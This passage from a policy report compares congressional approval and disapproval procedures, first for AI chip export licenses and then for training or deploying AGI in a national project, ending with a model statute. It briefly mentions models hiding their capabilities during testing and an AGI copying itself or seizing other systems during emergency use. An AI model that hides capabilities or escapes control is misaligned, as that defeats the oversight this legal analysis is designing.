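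A flat ban works like an approval procedure without a guaranteed vote, because the chips stay in the United States unless Congress passes a new law. But Commerce could relax the ban without a vote in Congress by raising the performance thresholds two years after submitting the required strategy. It would need other agencies' agreement, a finding that the change would not harm national security, and a 30-day consultation with the two committees.

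### One license under each bill

Suppose Commerce wants to license the sale of 100,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. In the table's scenario, the initial freeze has ended, and the President supports the sale and has enough votes in one house to sustain a veto.

| What happens in Congress | AI OVERWATCH Act | No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Neither house votes | Commerce can issue the license after 30 days | The company gets no chips |
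| One house opposes the sale | Commerce can issue the license after 30 days | The company gets no chips |
| Both houses oppose it by simple majorities | The President vetoes their resolution, and Commerce can issue the license | The company gets no chips |
| Both houses support it | Commerce can issue the license after 30 days | The sale goes ahead once the President signs the resolution |

If the company wanted top-end Blackwells instead, Commerce would have to refuse under Mast's bill. Krishnamoorthi's bill would treat them exactly like the H200s.

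Even two-thirds majorities might not act in time under Mast's bill. Congress has to *enact* the resolution within 30 days, so that period must include the President's review and any vote to override his veto. The Constitution gives him ten days, not counting Sundays, which comes to 11 or 12 calendar days. If the Senate committee also used the ten days allowed by the arms sales rules, both houses would have only eight or nine days to pass the resolution and then override the veto. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act addressed this by extending the wait after Congress passed a resolution, but Mast's bill does not.

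Congress could still pass a law against the sale after the deadline. But Nvidia could start shipping as soon as it had the license, and a later law could not bring back chips already shipped to China.

Mast's original bill borrowed the Senate's fast-track rules for arms sales, under which one senator can force a vote. In the House, a resolution would have had priority only after a committee reported it. The version he offered as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), contains neither rule. Opponents could therefore leave a resolution in committee or filibuster it in the Senate, and the license would go through without a vote. This is a serious loss because forcing members to vote on the record is one of the few things a disapproval procedure reliably does.

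The June version also has a drafting problem. If Commerce sends its notice between July 10 and September 7, it must wait 60 days before approving the license, presumably because Congress is away for much of the summer. But the clause on blocking a license still refers to a resolution enacted within 30 days. A resolution enacted on day 40 would come too late for that clause, although it would still be law and could itself prohibit the sale.

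Krishnamoorthi's bill has no fast-track rules, which helps opponents of a sale because the sale would need Congress's approval. The bill would probably amount to a near-total ban while in force.

### The White House objection

On January 21, 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill 42 to 2, with one member voting "present". The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes the bill as codifying security requirements from the administration's rule on the H200.

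The White House disagreed. Sacks shared a social media post that described the bill as an attack on the President's authority, adding the comment "Correct." About a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms within two days, some claiming that the bill would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" chip sales to China. That was false, because Congress could use the procedure only to block a sale.

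Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, answers the constitutional objection much as Giroti does for arms sales. The President controls exports because Congress has delegated its power over foreign commerce to him. Since 1949, it has done so in four comprehensive statutes on civilian technology with military uses. Congress has also taken decisions back. In its defense act for 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, out of concern about technology reaching China.

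He is right about exports, and the bill satisfies *Chadha* because it uses joint resolutions and an ordinary statutory ban. Sacks's objection makes more sense as a complaint about policy.

### What the arms-sale model leaves out

Khawam is less confident that the procedure would work. He argues that the formal 30-day review of arms sales is a backstop, and that the useful oversight happens earlier, in confidential consultations and holds. Mast's bill copies the formal notice but not the consultations.

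Khawam does not think Congress should write them into the bill, since they depend on being voluntary and private. But the executive has less reason to volunteer them when Congress designed the procedure to constrain a policy the President favors. Congress could then have to choose between allowing a sale it has not had time to understand and blocking it on incomplete information.

This is a weakness because chip sales are hard to evaluate from paperwork. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that the customer checks in the January rule would be hard to verify because a buyer can move the chips once they are in China. Under Mast's bill, Commerce would have to send Congress its analyses with the certifications, and the Director of National Intelligence could add a dissenting assessment. That would help the committees, but they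 would have only a month to question the evidence.

Khawam also hopes that formal notice would make decisions public, but the bill only requires Commerce to notify two committees and does not require anyone to publish the notice. Other members and the public might learn of a sale only if someone on those committees introduced a resolution or talked to the press.

For the most powerful chips, Khawam sees a good argument for replacing the ban with notice and review, with informal holds but no emergency waiver. A ban reflects how the threat looked when it was adopted and can remain in force after the reasons for it are gone. The arms sales procedure has lasted fifty years through changing circumstances. The executive could also quietly withdraw a proposed sale if it learned that Congress would object.

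Khawam concedes that this depends on an executive that regards congressional oversight as legitimate. The administration's treatment of holds on arms sales in 2025 suggests that Congress could not rely on such cooperation. Without it, notice and review would let the President sell top-end chips to China with the support of a third of one house. Neither bill requires congressional approval with a guaranteed vote. That requirement would address Khawam's worry about rigidity better, because Congress could lift the restriction for a particular sale without giving up control.

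### The defense bill

Supporters tried to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which is hard for a President to veto. The same approach had failed the year before with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed that act in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

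On April 30, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced *S. 4456* (2026), a companion to Mast's bill, with two more cosponsors from each party. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said it included the 30-day notice and the ban on the most capable chips.

In July Banks got a version into the Senate's defense bill. According to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months and require certifications to Congress before Commerce licenses less advanced ones. *Tech* (2026), a press report that his office reproduced, adds that negotiators had shortened the ban from two years. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense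 bill, while the Senate's bill had passed only in committee.

On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the defense bill, with two other bills, one on tracking exported chips and one on chipmaking equipment. They planned to release the final package within days.

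The ban on Blackwell-class chips therefore looked likely to pass Congress, but the fate of the review clause was less clear. Faisal writes that the package would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The list from Banks's office in July includes certifications to Congress but no resolution of disapproval. Both descriptions could fit the same text, because any 30-day notice gives Congress time to pass a law. The clause would add much more if it also guaranteed a vote, as Mast's original bill did for the Senate. It might apply to little at first, since Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China even under license.

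It was also unclear whether Trump supported the measures. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three bills, but Banks presents his version as putting Trump's existing restrictions into law, which would make it easier for the President to sign. Trump has also publicly backed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom senators questioned on December 3 about chip smuggling and export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A veto would put the whole defense bill at risk, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

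If Trump signs the package in December and the 18 months start then, the ban will expire around June 2028, while he is still in office. This expiry date would work against Congress, unlike one on a delegated power, because it would end a restriction on the President, who could veto a bill to renew it. The three-year limit in Krishnamoorthi's bill would also work against Congress, by ending the bill's approval requirement.

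## Whether decisions to train or deploy AGI can be put to a vote

Both chip bills attach Congress's vote to an export license, which exporters already need from the Commerce Department. Nobody needs a license to train an AI model. Companies decide when to train and release one, so there is no executive decision for Congress to approve or disapprove. Congress would first have to create such a decision, either by regulating the companies or by authorizing a government project.

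### Who decides now

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An earlier executive order lets companies voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

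Several bills before Congress would also leave the decision to the companies. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, the bill would not require government approval. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

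Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. But a developer that took part and gave the department what it requested could deploy its system even if the tests went badly.

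Other proposals would give the government a real decision to make. A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers of other advanced models would submit plans to the department before development and need its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

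Sanders had taken a different approach in March with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress enacted laws that met a list of conditions. One of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. The act would leave no decision to any official, and either house could keep the moratorium in force by declining to pass those laws.

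| Measure | Who decides whether to go ahead | What Congress could attach a vote to |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Nothing |
| Secure AI Act | The company, after giving access | Nothing |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The company, once it joins the testing program | No decision about a particular model |
| Senate draft | The company, unless the government blocks the model | A decision to block |
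| Sanders–Casar bill | The new department, for public deployment | The department's approval |
| Data center moratorium | Congress | The end of the moratorium |

The Senate draft would be an awkward basis for a veto, because the dangerous case is when the government chooses not to block a model, and Congress would have to treat that inaction as a reviewable decision. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, Congress could simply provide that the department's approval has no effect until a joint resolution is enacted.

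None of this looked close to becoming law in the fall of 2026. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and a Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Warner (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The new Democratic majorities may pass a bill in 2027, but Trump could veto it.

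The executive already decides which AI it uses. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their most advanced models on its classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Congress could require its approval for that step without licensing anyone. Requiring approval would be simpler still for a national AGI project, since federal officials would decide when to train as well as when to deploy.

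A law written for companies might not cover an AGI project run by the federal government. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill forbids any "person" to deploy an untested system, and courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless the statute indicates otherwise. The bill also requires the Energy Department to study "potential nationalization" as a response to superintelligence. If the government did nationalize AGI development, the bill's restriction might no longer apply.

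### Where one decision ends

Congress also needs a definite decision to vote on. An arms sale has a buyer, a price and a delivery date, but AI development is more continuous, and a project's leaders could avoid a vote by arranging the work to fall outside the legal definition of what requires one.

The usual starting point is a compute threshold, an amount of calculation in training above which the law applies. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses 10^26 operations, ten times the level in the EU's AI Act. Engineers can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it begins, which makes the threshold a good trigger for a vote on training. But better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Suppose a dangerous system takes 2×10^26 operations this year and engineers then halve that. Next year's project could build an equally dangerous system with exactly 10^26 operations,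 which is not above the threshold.

The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only an enacted joint resolution can put it into effect. This approval procedure could work against safety. It prevents a Secretary from acting alone to loosen the definition to help the industry, but also from tightening it as methods improve. If Congress does nothing, the law will gradually miss more of the systems it was meant to cover.

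A project can also divide one run into several. It might train a model with 9×10^25 operations, declare it finished, and then start another run from that model with 9×10^25 more. Neither run crosses the threshold, though the final model was trained with 1.8×10^26 operations. The bill refers to the computing used to train a system, which arguably covers the total, but it does not say whether training an earlier model counts. Congress could fix this by counting all the computing that went into a model, its predecessors, and any models that produced its training data.

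A harder case is a team of ten specialized models, each below the threshold, that together do what one AGI would do. The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". The project's lawyers would say that each model is a separate system, and its critics would say that the whole team is one program.

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on what a system can do. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This is close to the usual meaning of AGI, although people generally use "superintelligence" for something more powerful. A capability threshold corresponds more closely to the danger than a compute threshold does, but nobody can apply it with confidence before the model exists.

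Experts may not agree even then. When OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If a law had required Congress's approval to deploy an AGI, OpenAI could have argued that Brockman had only said the model might qualify. A President who wanted to deploy a government model quickly would make the same argument. The tests can also mislead because a model may hide what it can do, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists under "scheming behavior". Capability tests therefore suit a vote on deployment better than one on training, and somebody outside the project should judge the results.

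Further training can also change a model after Congress has approved it. Suppose Congress approves a model in January and the project then trains it a little more each week on the results of its own work. By June it may be far more capable, although no single week involved a large run, and Congress will not have voted on that version. The law could limit each approval to a named version and a fixed amount of additional training. Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but inspectors could check it against records of computer use.

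The last gap is internal use, which is probably the largest gap for a government project. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer deploys a system only when it gives access to someone outside its custody. A national project could therefore use a finished AGI for six months to design the next one and search foreign networks for weaknesses without deploying it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a House draft would require developers to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. Those reports would be useful, but they would not stop the use. For a secret project, the law has to define deployment as the first use of a system for anything other than testing in isolation.

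### Training runs and review periods

A training run can be shorter than a review period. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Five times as many chips would take about six days. If the law let training go ahead during a 30-day review, the model could be finished before Congress voted.

Developers also release new models quickly. A 90-day review of Astra that began on its release date would have ended on December 2, even counting every calendar day. By then OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The nuclear agreements law does not count recesses, so a review under its rules could take months longer.

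This pace hurts Congress under a disapproval procedure, since members may spend most of the period learning what they are supposed to judge. Under an approval procedure, the project has to wait. A wait before training need not delay the project much, because a large data center takes far longer to build than a model takes to train, and the project could submit its plan during construction. A wait before deployment would set the project back more, because a finished model would sit idle while foreign rivals kept working.

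Congress would know much more if it voted after training, when it could see test results. But it would have less control, because by then spies could steal the model, officials would be eager to use it, and the government would have spent the money to train it.

### Voting on a secret

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If a national AGI project also came under the intelligence agencies, much of what Congress needed to know would be classified.

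Congress can debate and legislate on secret matters. The Constitution lets each house keep parts of its journal secret, and either can close its doors for a debate. The Senate did so in April 1997 before voting on a chemical weapons treaty, and the House did so in March 2008 during a dispute over surveillance. Both houses then voted in public. Congress also writes classified annexes. Intelligence authorization laws set spending limits by referring to a classified schedule, which members can read in a secure room.

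A vote on AGI could combine these methods. The executive would send Congress a classified description of the planned training run, any member could read it, and the houses would debate it in closed session. The resolution could be a single public sentence approving the activity described in a document of a certain date. It would still be a joint resolution, so the secrecy would not be a problem under *Chadha*.

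The practical difficulties are greater. Few members have the technical background to question a classified plan, and their staff may lack the clearance to help. Voters would know how their representatives voted but couldn't judge those votes without seeing the plan. Congress could leave the matter to a few trusted members, as it does for the most sensitive covert operations, but after *Chadha* that group could object to a plan but couldn't legally block it.

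A public resolution also reveals that the project exists. In 1944 Congress funded the atomic bomb without most members knowing about it. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a handful of congressional leaders, who secured the money. A binding vote on AGI requires the government to give up that degree of secrecy, because members cannot vote on a project they don't know about.

### The President's constitutional objection

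A President who opposed such a law would argue that it intrudes on his powers as commander in chief and his authority over foreign affairs. This objection is separate from *Chadha*, because if the Constitution gives a power to the President alone, Congress cannot take it away even by a law that passes both houses and survives a veto.

Courts usually begin with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson, who as Roosevelt's Attorney General had kept the memorandum on the Lend-Lease veto, wrote a concurring opinion that sorts presidential actions by what Congress has done:

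| What Congress has done | The President's authority | Example for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest | A law directs him to build and deploy an AGI |
| Said nothing | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | He starts a project with general research money |
| Forbidden the action | At its "lowest ebb" | He trains an AGI although a law requires approval first |

The choice between approval and disapproval also affects the President's legal authority. That authority is greatest when Congress fails to block an action under a disapproval procedure. If he acts without the consent that an approval procedure requires, he can win in court only by showing that Congress had no power to legislate on the subject.

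In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace in their passports, because only the President may recognize foreign states and their territory. But the majority declined to endorse a general presidential power over foreign affairs. The Constitution also expressly gives Congress several powers that bear on AGI, including the powers to raise and support the armed forces, make rules for them, regulate commerce and control spending.

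The President's objection is weakest for training. Training an AGI is a way of acquiring a capability, and Congress decides which capabilities the government pays for. In 1993 it banned research that could lead to a new low-yield nuclear warhead. When it lifted the ban ten years later, it still required its own specific authorization before engineers could start developing one. Congress can presumably require the same for a training run. A President might reply that AGI is so decisive that defending the country requires building it, but Truman made a similar argument for seizing the steel mills, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

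**Civilian deployment.** Suppose the project wants to let federal agencies use its AGI to process tax returns, or to sell access to companies. Neither involves commanding troops, and Congress creates the agencies and regulates the commerce. The President could argue that he must be free to choose how his subordinates carry out the law, but Congress routinely limits the methods and equipment that agencies may use. He would have a better case if he offered the system to an ally as part of a negotiation. Congress could not tell him what to say in the talks, but it could still forbid the transfer, as it can forbid weapons exports.

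The objection has real force when the military needs to use AGI in an emergency. The Supreme Court said in the *Prize Cases* (1863) that a President must meet an invasion "without waiting for any special legislative authority". If a foreign cyberattack were shutting down power plants and the Pentagon had an AGI that could stop it within hours, a court would probably hesitate to apply a 30-day wait, and it is hard to imagine a President observing one.

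Even so, Congress can limit the President's power by statute, restricting how the military fights as well as what it owns. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. On the President's instructions, the Navy also stopped ships coming from those ports. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a captain personally liable for one such seizure, because Congress had authorized seizing only ships sailing to French ports.

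The two lines of cases allow a distinction based on time. The President's claim is strong while he is using an AGI to repel the attack, but it weakens if the system is still running after the attack ends. A law that allowed a few days of defensive use and then required approval would be much easier to defend than one that required approval from the first hour. But while soldiers can come home when their authority expires, an AGI that had copied itself or gained control of other systems during those days might be impossible to withdraw.

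The courts might never settle these questions. Members of Congress usually lack standing to sue, and a private person might not learn of a secret deployment in time to challenge it. The President's lawyers would probably decide whether the statute bound him, as they did before the Bergdahl exchange.

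## Statutory designs for a binding veto over a national AGI project

If the President's own lawyers are likely to decide what the law requires, Congress should leave them little to interpret. The table compares five designs for a law covering the project's most dangerous steps.

| Design | Valid under *Chadha*? | Can the President lawfully defeat it? | If Congress does nothing | Time for one decision | Easiest evasion |
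|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and disapproval | Yes | Yes, with just over a third of one house | The step goes ahead | A fixed wait, often 30 days | Finish before Congress can vote |
| Ban lifted by enacted approval | Yes | No, he needs both houses | The ban stays in force | Weeks with fast-track rules, no limit without them | Argue that the ban does not cover the step |
| Money released in stages by law | Yes | Only if he has other money | The project stops when its money runs out | Same as for a ban | Pay from other funds |
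| Authorization that expires at a capability level | Yes, if Congress does not control the finding | Partly, if his appointees run the tests | The project stops once testers report the level | No wait until the level, then the same as for a ban | Understate the test results |
| Consent of a small committee | No | Yes, by ignoring it | Depends on the clause | Days | Go ahead without consent |

Suppose 230 representatives and 54 senators oppose a training run that the President wants. Under notice and disapproval, they can pass a resolution against it, but they would be 60 representatives and 13 senators short of overriding his veto. Under a ban or staged funding, either the 230 representatives or the 54 senators could stop the run on their own, so these two designs, unlike notice and disapproval, give Congress a binding veto.

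Congress has used staged funding for a major weapon, the MX nuclear missile. The 1984 defense law allowed additional missiles only after the President reported that they were in the national interest and Congress passed two successive joint resolutions (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 631*). Reagan could not send his report until after March 1, 1985. On March 19 the Senate voted 55 to 45 to release the money, with ten Democrats in favor and eight Republicans against (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Frees MX Funds, 55 to 45*). The last of the four required votes came on March 28, when the House released $1.5 billion for 21 missiles by 217 to 210, a result that four representatives could have reversed by switching sides (Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210*, 1985).

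The form of the vote had changed since *Chadha*. In May 1983, a month before the ruling, the Senate had approved funding for the MX missile by concurrent resolution (Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 114*).

Staged funding works only if Congress keeps the stages short. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, with "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, according to The Washington Times (2024). With that authority, officials could commit money to years of work before Congress voted again.

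An authorization that expires when the project reaches a stated capability level would follow the technology more closely than one that expires on a set date, but someone must determine when the project has reached that level. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress's own agents cannot make a determination that binds the executive, and the President's appointees could delay expiration by disputing the tests. Congress could limit that delay by ending the authority at the stated level or after twelve months, whichever came first.

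A small committee would act fastest and keep secrets best. Congress has long liked giving committees the power to approve executive decisions. The Congressional Research Service cites an 1867 law that stopped further payments for repairing and furnishing the White House until a joint committee approved the accounts. After *Chadha*, such a committee can advise, but a President determined to have an AGI can ignore it.

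### Paralysis and the rival's advantage

A binding veto lets either house stop the project for a bad reason or none. A majority could withhold approval to win an unrelated fight over taxes, or a house could fail to get organized in time. Either would have the same effect as a considered judgment that the system was dangerous.

Delay also helps rivals. Suppose the American project is six months ahead of a foreign one and needs three approvals, each of which holds up work for a month. The votes would use up half the lead, and one refusal could use up the rest. Supporters of the project would make this argument. In 1985 Reagan said that releasing money for the MX missile would prove America's resolve to the Soviet Union, and Congress voted to release it.

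But a lead over a rival is valuable partly because it gives the leader time to check what it has built. If a dangerous AGI cannot be recalled, using a month of a six-month lead to decide seems reasonable. The argument is much weaker if the rival is only weeks behind and less careful. Congress would have to judge the size of the lead from intelligence that mostly comes from the executive, which is seeking the approval.

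A veto also does little if the President's party controls both houses and approves whatever he sends.

### Published proposals

The closest published proposal is O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026). He notes that soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders, while AI systems built to obey would not fear prosecution or have a crisis of conscience. If a few such systems did the work of whole departments, he argues, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of a department's head, whom the Senate has to confirm.

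O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI in "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use a system for one of these, the President would send Congress a detailed proposal. Congress could amend it and would then pass an ordinary law exempting only that system from the ban.

His plan would need changes before it could control an AGI project. He would approve testing and development in advance, because agencies need a working prototype to show Congress. That makes sense for a tool that helps prosecutors, but an AGI might be dangerous before anyone deploys it. He also relies on ordinary legislation, which a minority of senators can filibuster.

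Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, does cover training. She proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power over a government project. Its main job would be to approve training at each new level of computing and the use of finished models for research inside the project. The staff would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, at several checkpoints:

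- before the main training run
- after it, before further training that refines the model
- before anyone uses the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing

A supermajority of the proposed board would have to agree each time. One model for it is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Such a board would be part of the executive branch, so *Chadha* would not prohibit it, but it would not give Congress a veto either. A President could leave seats empty or appoint people who agreed with him, and might be able to remove those who did not.

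A footnote in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, suggests that especially high-stakes decisions in a centralized project could require approval "even from the legislature itself". The paper's main concern is that whoever controls such a project could use it to seize power. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that governments would probably design an AGI project during a crisis, when they tend to use existing templates. It recommends preparing one in advance that includes expiry dates, outside audits and oversight that works for classified programs.

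### A model statute

None of these works contains statutory text, so the draft below was written for this report as an illustration. It combines O'Keefe's default ban with three of Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints and staged funding. The time limits are invented.

1. *Prohibition.* No federal official or contractor may take a covered step unless a later law specifically approves it. An earlier law or a general appropriation does not count as approval.
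2. *Trigger.* There are three covered steps: starting a training run that takes a model's total computing above a set number; first using the model for anything except testing in isolation; and later giving it new kinds of work, new access or more training than Congress approved. The total includes earlier versions of the model and any models that produced its training data. Models that work together count as one. The executive may lower the number, but only a law may raise it.
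3. *Request.* The President sends Congress a one-sentence public notice and a classified description. The description covers the model, the computing limit, the contractors, the permitted users and uses, the safeguards against theft, all test results, any dissent among the staff, and the plan for shutting the system down. A named official signs it and is liable for false statements.
4. *Vote.* Leaders introduce a joint resolution of approval the next day. Committees have 14 days, and each house votes within 21 days of the request, after at most ten hours of debate. The committees may jointly offer one amendment that adds conditions. If either house refuses, the President must wait 30 days before asking again.
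5. *Expiry.* Each approval ends after a year, or immediately if the project breaks a condition.
6. *Emergency.* The President may use a trained and tested model for seven days to stop an attack that is under way. He must tell the leaders of both houses within 24 hours. He may not start a training run, connect the model to new systems beyond those needed to stop the attack, or repeat the exception for the same emergency. The model must then go back into isolation.
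7. *Money.* No funds from any source, including gifts, fees, foreign governments and unspent balances, may pay for an unapproved covered step. The same ban applies to federal staff, buildings and computers. Each approval releases a stated sum for the approved step.
8. *Inseverability.* If a court blocks the prohibition or the approval requirement, all authority and money for the project end, except what is needed to secure its models and shut them down.

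The prohibition names officials and contractors because a President cannot train an AGI alone and has broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. It also requires specific approval so that lawyers cannot treat a vague line in a spending bill as consent.

The trigger leaves out Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint between the main training run and later refinement. Congress would struggle to hold that many votes, and an expert board inside the project could handle this checkpoint. The executive may lower the computing threshold but not raise it, so the law can keep up with better training methods even if Congress does not act.

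Members of Congress would need help to judge an executive request for approval. O'Keefe doubts that they should depend on the executive's evaluators, which seems right when the executive is the one asking. He proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with secure computers, cleared experts, and separate staffs for the majority and minority. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it.

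The guaranteed vote is a concession to the President, but without it a filibuster could turn the law into a permanent ban, which a frustrated majority might soon repeal. In return, Congress gets a single amendment, so it can change the President's terms instead of only accepting or rejecting them. A Congress more worried about one-party control could drop the guarantee or require approval by three-fifths of the Senate.

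Unlike the waiver for arms sales, the draft's exception defines an emergency and limits what the President may do in one. It also excludes training, which loses little because a training run that takes weeks cannot stop an attack already under way. Irreversible harm could still occur within the seven days, however the exception is worded.

If the President's lawyers persuaded a court to strike down the approval requirement, the inseverability clause would end the project too. But the clause would also give opponents of an approved project a way to end it, by challenging the veto in court.

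Congress would have to put all of this in the law that creates or first funds the project, while the President still needs its agreement.

### One request before two Congresses

Suppose the draft is in force in 2027 and the President wants to start a 60-day training run on April 5, when a new data center will be ready. The votes in the table are invented.

| Date in 2027 | Willing Congress | Divided Congress |
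|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The President sends his request | The President sends his request |
| March 11 | Congress's technical office briefs members | Congress's technical office briefs members |
| March 17 | House approves, 251 to 180 | House approves, 222 to 209 |
| March 19 | Senate approves, 58 to 41 | Senate refuses, 47 to 52 |
| March 22 | The President signs, which releases the money | The ban stays in force |
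| April 5 | The run begins on schedule | The data center can train only smaller models |
| April 19 | The run continues | The President asks again, with a lower computing limit and outside testers |
| May 7 | The run continues | Senate refuses again, 49 to 50 |
| June 4 | The run ends and isolated testing begins | The project has no AGI to test |
| July 6 | The President asks to use the model for cyber defense | He is free to send a third request |
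| July 23 | Both houses approve | No approval |
| July 26 | The President signs, and use begins | The project is 16 weeks behind schedule |

If Congress is willing, the vote on training adds no delay, because the data center is still under construction, and the vote on use adds 20 days. That pace is demanding but possible. Congress passed two resolutions on the MX missile in less than four weeks, and here it would need to pass only one.

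With a divided Congress, a rival that began four months behind has nearly caught up by late July. The President's concessions in April won over two senators, and a third request with more safeguards might pass. This bargaining is probably the main benefit of the design. Under a disapproval procedure he would have had no reason to offer outside testing, because the House supported him from the start and the run would have begun on April 5 anyway.

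The draft would not stop a private company from training the model at its own expense without a government contract, though the government would need approval to use the model. Closing that gap would require a law that covers private developers.

### Who could sue

A President might also disobey the statute, as a recent dispute shows. Federal law has long required Congress's express authority for new structures on federal public grounds in Washington, but Trump tore down the East Wing of the White House to build a $400 million ballroom. Members of Congress (2026) told the federal appeals court that Congress had not authorized the project or appropriated money for it.

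On August 31, 2026, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let construction of Trump's ballroom continue, overriding two lower court rulings (Weber (2026), in *Split Supreme Court lets Trump build his ballroom*). The Court thought that the preservation group behind the lawsuit probably lacked standing, and it did not decide whether the project was legal (Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Supreme Court Hands Trump a Win in Ballroom Plans*). Chief Justice Roberts wrote in dissent that the project "is likely unlawful" (Mause (2026), in *Supreme Court Allows Construction on Trump's Ballroom to Continue*). A clear requirement for Congress's consent can therefore go unenforced during construction.

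The members in the ballroom case took part as friends of the court, not as plaintiffs. Individual legislators have had little success suing since *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which six members of Congress challenged the line-item veto. The statute authorized any member to sue, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the members complained of a loss of power by Congress as a whole and had suffered no personal injury. New York City and others who had lost specific benefits then sued, and won in 1998.

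The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation* describes one main exception. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the Supreme Court let Kansas state senators sue because their votes would have defeated a constitutional amendment if the lieutenant governor had not broken a tie. The 52 senators in the example above would have a similar argument if the President started the run anyway, since they had defeated the only measure that could make it lawful. Under a disapproval procedure, opponents without the votes to override a veto could not make this argument. The senators' argument is respectable, but courts have read *Coleman* narrowly, and a judge could answer that Congress can still impeach the President and control spending.

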